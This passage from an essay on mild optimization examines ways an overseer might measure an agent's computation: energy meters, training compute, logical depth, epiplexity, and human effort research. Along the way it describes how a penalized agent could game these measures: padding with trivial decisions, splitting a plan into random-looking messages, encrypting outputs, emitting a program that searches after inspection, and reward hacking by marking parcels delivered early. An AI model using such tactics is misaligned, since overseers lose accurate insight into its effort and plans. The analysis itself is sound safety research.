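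The same computation can use different amounts of energy under different conditions. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 AI models in 1,858 configurations on two generations of Nvidia chips. Processing more requests together reduced the energy per token by a factor of three to five, because a chip draws some power even when most of its circuits are idle, and a larger batch divides that power among more tokens. The planner's measured energy use, like its elapsed time, would therefore depend on who else was using the machine. At matched response speeds, the newer chip used a median of 35% less energy for language models, but individual results ranged from 82% less to 53% more.

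*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026), an independent benchmark from the University of Oxford, covers more models and hardware. Yang and Armour measured the electricity chips used to run 86 downloadable models on seven sets of tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems. They tested one group of models on four kinds of hardware. The table shows energy use relative to the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip.

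| Hardware | Energy for the same models and tasks |
|---|---|
| GB10, a desktop chip | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| GH200, a server chip | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 |
| Two older RTX A6000 chips | 1.9 to 2.2 |

An agent could thus cut its energy use to about a third by moving from the oldest hardware to the GB10, without computing any less. The GB10 saves energy by drawing much less power for a longer time, so a penalty on elapsed time would have counted against the same move. However, the models' efficiency ranking hardly changed between machines, so an overseer could use energy to compare two models on one machine, even though the number of joules means little on another.

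Measuring energy also shows differences that a token count misses. Ranking models by tokens generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use, and two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed in energy use by a factor of 23. When Yang and Armour switched on written reasoning in models that allow the choice, energy use rose by a factor of 3.7 on average. The median score rose by 4.5 points out of 100, although 8 of the 44 configurations did worse. So on fixed hardware, a penalty on energy use would fall heavily on written reasoning.

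### Where the measurement stops

Yang and Armour metered only the AI chips. A data centre also runs ordinary processors, spare machines and cooling equipment, and Google has measured how much energy these add. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) in May 2025.

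| Source of energy use | Watt-hours per prompt | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.24 |

They also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, to match the way most earlier studies had measured energy. It covers only active AI chips and comes from the most efficient tenth of data centres. The full figure is 2.4 times as high, partly because it covers more than the active chips and partly because the data centres differ. In the same data centres, counting everything else raises the total to 1.72 times the energy of the active chips. For the route planner, this would increase the energy for the same 1,000 candidates from 7,000 joules to about 12,000.

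Even the full figure leaves out the energy used to train the model and the energy used by the user's device and networks outside Google. The choice of a typical prompt also matters, because a small share of prompts use far more energy than the rest, which would raise an average but not a median.

Over the year to May 2025, the energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. By the end of that year, a fixed charge per joule would have limited computation much less than at the start. In the ticket machine, each ticket stands for a plan. Suppose the price of 0.02 per ticket is a charge for energy. If the energy per ticket fell by a factor of 33, the player would buy 29 tickets on average instead of 5. The chance of ending with a ticket above 0.999, where plans exploit a mistake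 in the goal, would rise from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 35.

### Charging an agent for energy

One advantage of penalizing energy use is that existing meters can measure it without any theory of which physical events are steps in a computation. Another is that the penalty can cover action as well as planning. The AI that paints a thousand spare cars to be sure of one pink car would also be penalized for the energy the paint factory uses, so the penalty would discourage extreme plans even when they took little computation to find.

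But a meter that covers everything combines the energy used for thinking with the energy used for acting, and in many tasks acting uses much more. An electric delivery van uses roughly a million joules per kilometre, so a decision by the route planner takes as much energy as driving 7 metres. If the planner were penalised for the company's total energy use, scoring another 100,000 candidates would be worthwhile whenever it was likely to save one kilometre of driving. The penalty would then make the planner search harder than it would without one.

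Separate meters for the chip and the vans would solve this for the planner, but not for an agent whose actions are themselves computations, such as one that writes and runs software. A meter on the chip would also not measure the energy used by the remote solver, which would be 7 million joules per problem on similar hardware.

An agent penalized for using energy also gains by designing more efficient chips. This would not make its optimization milder, though some people would welcome the chips. The planner's hardware could become tens of millions of times more efficient before reaching Landauer's bound, and reversible computing could take it further.

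### Negentropy

A reader who replied to Kinniment's essay on mild behaviour proposed charging for negentropy instead of energy or computing time, and argued that this would make the system "genuinely bounded". Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum it could have. A computer turns the electricity it uses into heat, so the planner's 7,000 joules of electricity become 7,000 joules of heat. The amount of energy stays the same, but electricity is orderly energy that can do work, and heat at the temperature of the surroundings cannot. A charge for negentropy would apply directly to this loss of order.

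A penalty on energy use differs from a penalty on negentropy use in several cases. If the planner charges a van's battery, the energy penalty counts all the electricity at once, while most of the negentropy remains in the battery until the van drives. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of deep space, releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvins, so an agent penalized for energy use has a reason to compute somewhere cold. The erasure uses up one bit of negentropy at either temperature.

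Condon and colleagues mention that a computer can also get rid of unwanted bits by writing them onto blank memory outside the machine. This need not release heat, but it uses up the blank memory, which is a store of negentropy. Fagan's speculative theory extends Landauer's bound to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. If it is correct, a device could erase information by using a quantity that an energy meter does not measure.

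For present-day chips, a charge for negentropy is almost the same as a charge for energy. Turning 7,000 joules of electricity into heat at room temperature uses up about 2.4 × 10²⁴ bits of negentropy, and at most 3.2 × 10¹⁶ of those bits come from erasing numbers. A charge for negentropy would therefore still favor efficient chips and count thinking and driving together. A small supply of negentropy limits how much an agent can erase and how much it can irreversibly change the world, but a slow enough reversible computer could run a very long search on that supply.

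It is also hard to decide which losses of negentropy to count against an agent. The sun and every living thing use up negentropy all the time, and an agent penalized for all of it would have a reason to stop them. Fagan's theory deals with a similar problem by subtracting what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, so that an agent gets no credit for a large event it only witnesses. With that correction, the route planner would not be penalized for the negentropy the sun uses up. But if the penalty could be negative, the planner could be rewarded for shutting down a rival company's computers.

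## Computation stored in trained weights

Operations, elapsed time, serial depth and energy all describe what happens while an agent makes a decision. Most of the computation behind a trained network's decision usually happened long before, during training. When the route planner schedules today's vans, the chip's energy meter records none of the energy used for the planner's 10²¹ training FLOPs.

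### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two ways of finding good answers. Direct optimization searches for the best answer when a situation arises, as a chess program does when it works through possible continuations. Amortized optimization trains a network in advance to map situations to answers, then evaluates it once for each new situation, which spreads the work of training over many uses.

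The formal version below follows Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. Let x be a situation, such as today's orders, let y be an answer, such as a delivery plan, and let f(y; x) be what that plan would cost today. Direct optimization solves

y*(x) = arg min_y f(y; x),

which means finding the plan with the lowest cost for today's orders. Amortized optimization solves

θ* = arg min_θ E[f(ŷ_θ(x); x)],

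where ŷ_θ is a network with weights θ, and E is the average over the kinds of days the company expects. The company solves this second problem once, in training. Every morning afterwards the network outputs the plan ŷ_θ*(x) without consulting f again. If good plans already exist for some past days, training can instead minimize the average squared distance between the network's plans and those, E[‖ŷ_θ(x) − y*(x)‖²]. Somebody then has to find the example plans first, often by direct optimization.

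The saving can be very large. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

Many real systems mix the two methods. The route planner learned how to score a plan during training, but it compares 1,000 plans when it makes a decision. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it also uses f while producing its answer, for example by starting from a learned guess and improving it in a few steps. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary of Millidge's post, treats the two methods as ends of a spectrum.

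A more serious objection, raised in the replies to the original post, is that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer requires, so a network that seems only to evaluate a learned map might be searching internally. Millidge accepts that this could happen but expects powerful search to be difficult for a network with a fixed number of layers.

### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration of amortized planning, a chess network from Google DeepMind. The researchers took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. To play, the network scores each legal move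 and chooses the highest, without searching any continuations.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,713 for Stockfish at the time limit used for the training scores. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data, so it had not simply memorized positions. The program did use some search. When the network's top five moves all seemed certain to win, it tended to switch between plans, so the program ran Stockfish and played the move Stockfish chose.

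Most of the search took place before the first game. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each move it scored, which adds up to about 24 years on a single processor. Training then processed about 41 billion examples. A common estimate is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token in training and 2 in use, so each example took about three times as much computation as scoring a move in play. Choosing a move means scoring roughly 30 legal moves, so training took about as much computation as choosing 4 billion moves, not including Stockfish's 24 years.

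Later networks play better with far less computation per move. The table comes from a tournament that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) ran between several networks without explicit search.

| Network | Rating | FLOPs per move |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 9 million parameters | 2,044 | 14.2 billion |
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, one pass per move | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
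| Chessformer, scoring every legal move | 2,466 | 152 billion |

Chessformer's one-pass version uses about a fifty-sixth as many FLOPs per move as the larger DeepMind network and is slightly stronger. Some of this improvement comes from a better design, but Chessformer also learned from search. Its training games came from an earlier run of Leela Chess Zero, in which a network with 100 million parameters searched 600 nodes before each move. Generating such games takes by far the most computation of any part of the process, and Monroe and colleagues avoided it by reusing existing games.

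Training can also improve a network without further search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) had Chessformer play against itself, choosing each move in a single pass, and learn from the results. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved in a test set rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and it played at least as well as before. They call such networks master-level rather than grandmaster-level because the ratings come from fast online games and matches between programs.

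A chess network may search internally even when the program around it runs "without search". *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that an earlier Leela network uses information about future moves within a single pass, but did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later found evidence that it does, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Counting FLOPs cannot reveal any of this, because a pass takes the same number of operations whether the weights encode look-ahead or a rule of thumb.

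### How much search training can replace

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and tested snapshots of them on the largest board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes per move. For the same playing strength, ten times as much training cut the computation needed per move by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single node.

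Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training to improve play, since search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve moves in every position that might occur. But training does not have to be repeated for each move.

Language models seem to have a less favourable rate, at least for one kind of training. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) examines reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers after it has learned to predict text. Ord compared OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models. On a mathematics test, using a hundred times as much computation per answer typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Achieving the same improvement through reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Multiplying training by ten therefore improved scores only about as much as tripling the computation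 per answer.

The data behind this estimate are thin. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the main chart, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope of such a curve. It also describes other ways computation moves out of the decision. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and newer models reason more concisely. Scoring 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million with a newer model that December.

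If the Hex rate applied to the route planner, the company could train it with 10²² FLOPs instead of 10²¹ and get equally good plans from 67 candidates instead of 1,000. The extra training would save computation overall only after 9.6 million decisions, but a measure that counted only the computation used for decisions would fall to a fifteenth of its previous level on the first day.

Developers already make this kind of calculation. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied language models that answer a question several times, where one correct answer is enough. They fixed one compute budget for training and another for answering, and fitted formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. Without the answering budget, the formulas matched the usual advice of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Including it made the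 best choice a much smaller model trained on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model can make more attempts within the same budget.

### Three ways to charge for training

Let T be the FLOPs used in training, c the FLOPs used in one decision, and N the number of decisions the agent makes before its owner replaces it. For each decision, an overseer could count only the FLOPs used in making it (c), add its share of the training FLOPs (T/N + c), or add all the training FLOPs (T + c). For the route planner, these three methods give the following FLOPs per decision.

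| Decisions in total | Decision only | With a share of training | With all the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1.001 × 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ |
| 1 million | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁵ | 1.001 × 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ |

If the planner makes a million decisions, each decision's share of the training computation is 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the same amount used to make the decision itself. If it makes only 1,000, each share is a thousand times that amount.

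Dividing by N gives a measure of effort that depends on the future. Suppose the planner would have made a million decisions, but the company goes bankrupt after 1,000. The bankruptcy multiplies the measured effort behind the planner's first decision by 500, although it doesn't change what the chip computed that day. Accountants accept a similar dependence when they spread the price of a van over its expected life, because they want to know whether the business covers its costs. A measure of how hard an agent worked on one plan should not depend on what happens to the business afterward.

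The share is also easy to manipulate. A planner that had to keep the computation of each decision under a cap could add 999,000 trivial decisions, each scoring a single candidate. Together these would use about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a thousandth of the training computation, but they would cut the training share of each real decision from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

Counting the full training run toward every decision requires no forecasts, but it counts the same computation repeatedly. Over a million decisions, the total would be 10²⁷ FLOPs, although training and decisions together used 2 × 10²¹. This method also obscures the amount of search, because scoring a million candidates instead of 1,000 would raise the planner's total for a decision by only 0.1%.

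Penalizing an agent for its past training does not change which option is best for it, because the penalty lowers every option's score by the same amount. The penalty matters only to someone who can still decide how much training to do, including the designers and any agent that can train a successor.

It is also not always clear when a decision begins. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave language models the background to a problem before the question and had them write down inferences that might be useful later. On two sets of mathematics problems, the models then needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, with tokens priced ten times higher while a user was waiting. This earlier computation was not training,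 because the weights did not change, but a measurement that started when the question arrived would have left it out. The route planner could likewise process the map before anyone requests a route.

### How far back to count

Anyone who counts a model's training computation also has to decide whether to count the earlier computation that the training relied on. In distillation, for example, a student model's training relies on the computation used to train its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested distillation on language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When training computation was limited, distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but ordinary training was better if developers had to train a teacher for a single student. An overseer who leaves out the teacher,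 as the EU's rules allow, could therefore record a decrease in computation when the total had increased.

A system used to train a network may itself have been trained on the output of another system. DeepMind's chess network learned from Stockfish 16, whose evaluation network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish. That version relied on rules of thumb written by people. The positions used to train DeepMind's network came from games between people, who had also spent time thinking about their moves.

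People did an enormous amount of work to write the text that language models are trained on. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models. It assumes a writing speed of 30 words per minute, with almost no time to think, and a wage of $3.85 an hour. Even so, the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. Typing the route planner's 170 billion training tokens at that speed would take one person about 11,000 years without a break, counting each token as a word. However, money and hours can't be added to a FLOP count without first deciding what counts as an operation in a brain.

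The people who wrote the text had brains shaped by evolution over hundreds of millions of years. One reply to Millidge's post lists natural selection as a very slow way of acquiring the experience that good habits require. If an overseer counted evolution's computation, every decision by every agent would get almost the same enormous total. Counting only the computation the developer paid for would give a usable figure, but it would leave out the computation that produced existing data, such as the search behind the games used to train Monroe and colleagues' network.

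### Learned habits and visible search

Because of these difficulties, an overseer might well charge only for the computation used in the decision. This favours learned habits. The route planner uses 10¹⁵ FLOPs to score 1,000 candidates, while a network of the same size that had learned to write a 500-token plan directly would use 10¹², so the company would pay a thousandth of the charge. But the network would not produce the list of candidates and scores, which an overseer could have read to see what the planner had considered and why it chose as it did.

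This may be harmless, or even an improvement. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before. Millidge argues that an amortized system tends to stay close to the behaviour in its training data, and that extra computation mainly makes it a better model of that data. Developers can test a fixed network before they use it, and it will not search harder when the stakes rise. DeepMind's network also remained weaker than the engine it copied. If the training examples are modest plans that people have approved, a network that tends to produce such plans is close to what mild optimization was supposed to achieve.

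In the ticket machine, tickets above 0.999 are dangerous because they represent plans that exploit a mistake in the goal. A player who pays 0.02 per ticket ends up with one of these once in 200 games. Now suppose that training has given the player the habit of drawing only tickets between 0.99 and 1. The first ticket is then always good enough to stop at, so the player buys one ticket for 0.02 and gets a dangerous one once in ten games. A meter would show less thinking than before, and raising the price to 0.1 would change nothing, because the player would still buy one ticket.

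Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained to copy a teacher sometimes outperform it, and Miłosz and colleagues improved their network with rewards instead of examples. Another reply to Millidge's post compares two ways of getting high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers can generate many answers and keep the best, or train the language model until its first answer scores well. Both methods can raise the score so far that it no longer reflects what people want, although they do so in different patterns.

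The reassuring argument is therefore strongest for networks that imitate approved behaviour and weakest for networks trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a score. A route planner trained to minimize recorded delivery costs might have learned to mark parcels as delivered before they arrive. It could do this in a single pass, which incurs the lowest penalty on the scale, so an overseer who penalizes the computation used in decisions also has to examine what the training rewarded.

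## How much computation an output contains

To count the training behind a decision, an overseer has to reconstruct a history that may go back years. The overseer could instead look in the plan itself for evidence of a long computation. In *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) recount an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description from which it is easy to calculate. A random number of similar size has no short description. The largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description, but calculating it means factoring a 41-digit number. Anyone who writes down that prime has almost certainly done the factoring or copied the result from someone who did.

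### Logical depth

Charles Bennett turned this idea into a measure called logical depth. The simplest version would be the running time of the shortest program that prints the object, but a slight change to the object or the programming language can change that time greatly. Suppose the shortest program for an 8,000-bit delivery plan has 7,990 bits and runs for 2⁶⁰ steps, while a program of 8,020 bits stores the plan and prints it in 8,000 steps. The programs differ in length by only 30 bits, so a slight change could make the second program the shorter one, and the measure would fall from about 10¹⁸ steps to 8,000.

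Bennett therefore added a significance level, s. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on a universal computer U, then

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

The depth is the running time of the fastest program within s bits of the shortest. The plan's depth is 2⁶⁰ when s is below 30 and 8,000 when s is 30 or more. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, compares the significance level s to confidence in a statistical test. To believe that a deep object came from a faster process, we would have to accept a coincidence about as unlikely as tossing s tails in a row.

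| Output | Nearly shortest description | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | An instruction to print a million zeros | Shallow |
| A million random digits | The digits themselves | Shallow |
| A million digits of pi | A short program that calculates pi | Possibly deeper, but unproven |
| Daily positions of the planets for 300 years | The laws of motion and the planets' state on one day | Probably deeper |

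Random digits are shallow because a program that simply stores and prints them is close to the shortest that can produce them. The digits of pi look as random, but a short program can calculate them. A laptop can calculate a million of them in about a second, so they can't be very deep, and nobody has ruled out a faster program of similar length.

The planetary table has about 110,000 rows, but fewer than 60 starting numbers are enough to calculate it. A table for just one day would be shallow, because listing the positions directly is shorter than giving the data needed to calculate them. Listing them takes three numbers per planet, while calculating them from an earlier day takes seven (one for mass and three each for position and velocity).

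An object's depth can also be much less than its age suggests. Old rocks contain physical evidence of how long ago they solidified, but Bennett would not call them deep if a computer could simulate their ageing quickly.

### The slow growth law

A fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. Bennett calls this the slow growth law. It is easiest to prove with a slightly different definition of depth, from Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*. Under this definition, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits.

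1. Let x be a shallow object. Some fast program p prints x, and nobody can compress p by much.
2. Let f be a short, fast process that turns x into y. Running p and then f is a fast way to produce y.
3. If y were deep, it would be possible to compress the combined program by many bits.
4. Since f is short, nearly all of that saving would have to come from p, which contradicts the first step.

If f also tosses coins, the saving could come from the results of the tosses, but results that can be compressed by k bits occur with probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ.

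Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrients. The flask will not quickly fill with bacteria by itself, but it will if someone adds a single bacterium. That bacterium is already deep because it is the product of long evolution, and copying a deep object adds little depth.

A trained network plays the same role as the bacterium. The route planner might produce a deep plan in ten seconds, but only because its weights are already deep. Weights can become deep through long training, as in the chess program AlphaZero. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of chess and the training algorithm are both simple to describe, but producing the weights from them takes thousands of hours on specialized chips.

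Depth is attractive as a measure for embedded agents because the overseer can use it without measuring the computation on every machine or deciding where the agent ends. A deep plan is evidence that the computation was done, whether by the planner, the remote solver or a training run several years ago. However, the overseer can't tell from the plan which of these did it.

### Where depth and effort differ

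An agent's output can be deep just because the agent copied something deep. Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can on the ground outside a hotel and argued that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer, since a pull-tab is so implausible without a civilization. The street names in a delivery plan are also products of a civilization's history. An overseer could exclude this history by measuring the plan's depth relative to the map and the day's orders, as the conditional version of Kt does.

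Depth and Kt can also underestimate computation when a long search has a simple answer. If the planner compares a trillion routes and outputs "turn left", the output is shallow. The planner usually outputs the number of the best plan out of 1,000, which takes ten bits, while Bennett estimates that an object needs a few thousand bits before its depth is reasonably robust.

Depth also leaves out wasted effort. An agent might search for a year to find a plan that some short program could have found in a second. The plan's depth is then at most a second's worth of steps, even if nobody has discovered that program.

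Depth is a running time, so it depends on the reference computer much more than program length does. If the computer can run steps in parallel, depth is closer to the length of the longest chain of dependent operations than to the total number of operations.

No general method can calculate depth, for the same reason that none can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. An overseer could prove that a plan is deep with an exponential amount of work, but nobody can prove that a plan is shallow, because a plan that looks random may turn out to have a short, slow program. Estimates therefore tend to be too low, which benefits an agent that is penalized for depth.

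Such an agent could also hide the depth of a plan by splitting it across two messages. The first would be a random string as long as the plan. The second would have a 1 wherever the plan and the random string differ, and a 0 elsewhere. Each message on its own is random and therefore shallow, but anyone who has both can recover the plan immediately, so the overseer would have to examine all of the agent's messages together.

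### Sophistication

Depth measures the structure in an object by the time needed to produce it. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel proposed in the 1980s, measures it by the length of a description. We divide a nearly shortest description of the object into a program p, which captures the object's regularities, and data d, which supplies the rest. The sophistication is the length of the shortest such p:

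soph_c(x) = min { |p| : U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The program must halt on every input, and c is the number of extra bits allowed. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin a million times and gets heads two-thirds of the time. The program only has to specify the number of heads, which takes about 20 bits. The data then identifies the exact sequence among those with that many heads, which takes about 918,000 bits. The sequence is long and hard to compress, but it has almost no sophistication because the program is so short.

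Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) proved in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that the two measures are nearly equivalent when depth is expressed in bits instead of steps. The conversion replaces a running time t with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. Depth and sophistication then differ by at most a constant multiple of log |x|, provided that the significance levels can also shift by that much.

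The result is of little use for measuring an agent's computation, because the conversion removes nearly all the differences that matter in practice. A very short program can count to 10¹⁵ or to 10²¹, so the route planner's decision and its whole training run would differ by only a few bits. Sophistication can also be unstable. Antunes and colleagues show that for some strings, a small increase in c lowers the sophistication by at least three-quarters of the string's length. Depth has a similar problem. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* constructs strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function at one significance level but not at another.

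### Practical substitutes

One substitute for depth is the time a computer takes to decompress a file. The compressed file stands in for the shortest program, and decompressing it stands in for running that program. This method is easy to use, but ordinary compression software finds only simple patterns. It would treat the digits of pi as random, for example, and miss the calculation that produces them.

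Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, propose a substitute for language models that write out their reasoning. Their effective logical depth measures how many of the written steps the answer depends on. Let ρ(t) be the probability that deleting step t turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For reasoning with T steps,

effective logical depth = c × (ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(T)),

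where c is a scaling constant. A long text full of padding would score close to zero.

One test of this idea had models add up 4, 8, 16 or 32 whole numbers between −9 and 9. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, had to answer immediately, it was right 34.4% of the time with four numbers and 1.2% with 32. When it wrote down every running total, it was right 100% of the time with four numbers and 57.6% with 32. When it was given the first four of 32 running totals and had to answer without writing any more, it got every answer wrong.

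In a second test, Wang and colleagues cut one step and everything after it from correct solutions, then let the model continue. With 32 numbers, the model failed 53.2% of the time when the cut came in the first 15% of the steps, but only 12.4% when it came in the last 30%. Adding up the failure rates, with c = 1, gives an effective logical depth of about 0.3 for four numbers and 7 for 32. The measure rises with the length of the calculation, as it should. But an early cut also leaves the model more work to do, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the early steps contained more of the reasoning.

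The result also depends heavily on the instructions. Wang and colleagues deleted the first three steps of each human-written solution to a set of school mathematics problems. When the model only had to read the answer off the remaining text, it was still right at least 97.6% of the time. When it was also given the question and had to solve the problem again, its accuracy fell to 76.5% for one style of solution and 79.8% for another. These figures cover only problems that it had got right with the full solution. An agent whose computation is measured this way could also write every step twice, so that deleting one copy would not lower its accuracy.

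Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Let X be the data, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data within T steps. Choose the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

which is the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The epiplexity is |P| for this program, and the second term measures what still looks random to the learner. In practice, researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and adding up how far its error at each stage exceeds its final error.

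In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random starting row, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | How the models learned | Randomness left | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
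| 15 | Almost perfect predictions very quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow, continuing improvement | Medium | High |

Simulating any of these rules takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row, so the same amount of computation produced very different amounts of epiplexity. This makes epiplexity useful for choosing training data, as Finzi and colleagues intended, but a poor measure of the computation used to produce an output. They also prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for a learner limited to polynomial time, so an agent could lower the measured epiplexity of its plans by encrypting them.

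### Charging for depth

Suppose a designer could measure logical depth perfectly and penalized an agent for the depth of its plans. The agent would prefer shallow plans, whatever their consequences. "Paint every car in the city pink" is a very shallow plan. A plan to paint one car while its owner is at work, on a dry day and without blocking the neighbours' drives, might take a lot of computation to work out and so receive a larger penalty.

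The agent could still search for any length of time. In the ticket machine, this charge would not rise with the number of tickets, so the player could keep drawing until one of the dangerous tickets above 0.999 happened to stand for a simple plan. The agent could also output a short program that did the search after the overseer had inspected the program. Bennett's essay calls such programs ambitious, because they cause a long computation but contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

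Counting the depth of everything the agent affects toward its computation would be more dangerous. Living things are deep, but Bennett notes that bacteria become shallow again once they decay into a mixture of carbon dioxide, water and other simple substances. An agent could then reduce its measured computation by killing whatever it came across and leaving it to decay.

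## How mental effort is measured in people

Nobody can count the operations in a brain, so psychologists measure mental effort indirectly, by recording how the body responds to a task, asking people how hard it felt, or finding out what people will give up to avoid it. The results are relevant to mild optimization because people limit their own thinking and often stop well before finding the best answer.

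### Difficulty, exertion and felt effort

Difficulty is a property of a task, such as how often people fail at it. Exertion is the amount of mental work someone puts in, and felt effort is how demanding that work seems to them. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, explain that these three don't always rise and fall together. A blurred picture can be difficult to recognise without demanding much effort. Exertion can fall as difficulty rises, because people stop trying when a task looks impossible or success isn't worth the trouble. People's hearts and blood vessels respond most strongly to important tasks that are hard but possible. In a state called flow, people absorbed in a task that matches their skill can concentrate intensely and feel little effort.

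A compute penalty is meant to penalize exertion, but most psychological measures capture felt effort. Much of the evidence comes from a memory test called the N-back task. Participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter N places earlier. If the letters are K, T, K, the third is a match in the 2-back version but not in the 1-back version. With a higher N, participants have to remember more letters and keep track of their order.

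### Pupils, ratings and choices

In 1966 Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty read people strings of three to seven digits, one digit per second, and asked them to repeat each string. The listeners' pupils widened with each digit they held in memory and narrowed as they repeated the digits. Longer strings produced wider pupils. Pupil size is useful because it tracks mental load from second to second and is hard to fake. But mental work usually changes pupil diameter by no more than about half a millimetre, and pupils also respond to light and emotion. Researchers therefore keep the lighting constant and average over many trials.

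Asking people to rate their effort is simpler. The NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire, has them rate a task's mental demand, effort, frustration and three other aspects. Otto and colleagues report that ratings of effort rise with N in the N-back task. However, people rate the same task differently depending on what they compare it with.

Wouter Kool and colleagues developed a test in 2010 that relies on choices instead. Participants repeatedly pick one of two options, and after each pick they see a number and have to say either whether it is odd or even or whether it is large or small. With one option the question usually changes from one number to the next, and with the other it changes only 10% of the time. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people took a test of this kind and chose the less demanding option 65% of the time on average. They were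 right 95% of the time with that option and 93% with the other, so a wish to avoid mistakes could explain part of the preference. People with higher IQs avoided the demanding option slightly more, which suggests that avoidance doesn't simply reflect an inability to do the task.

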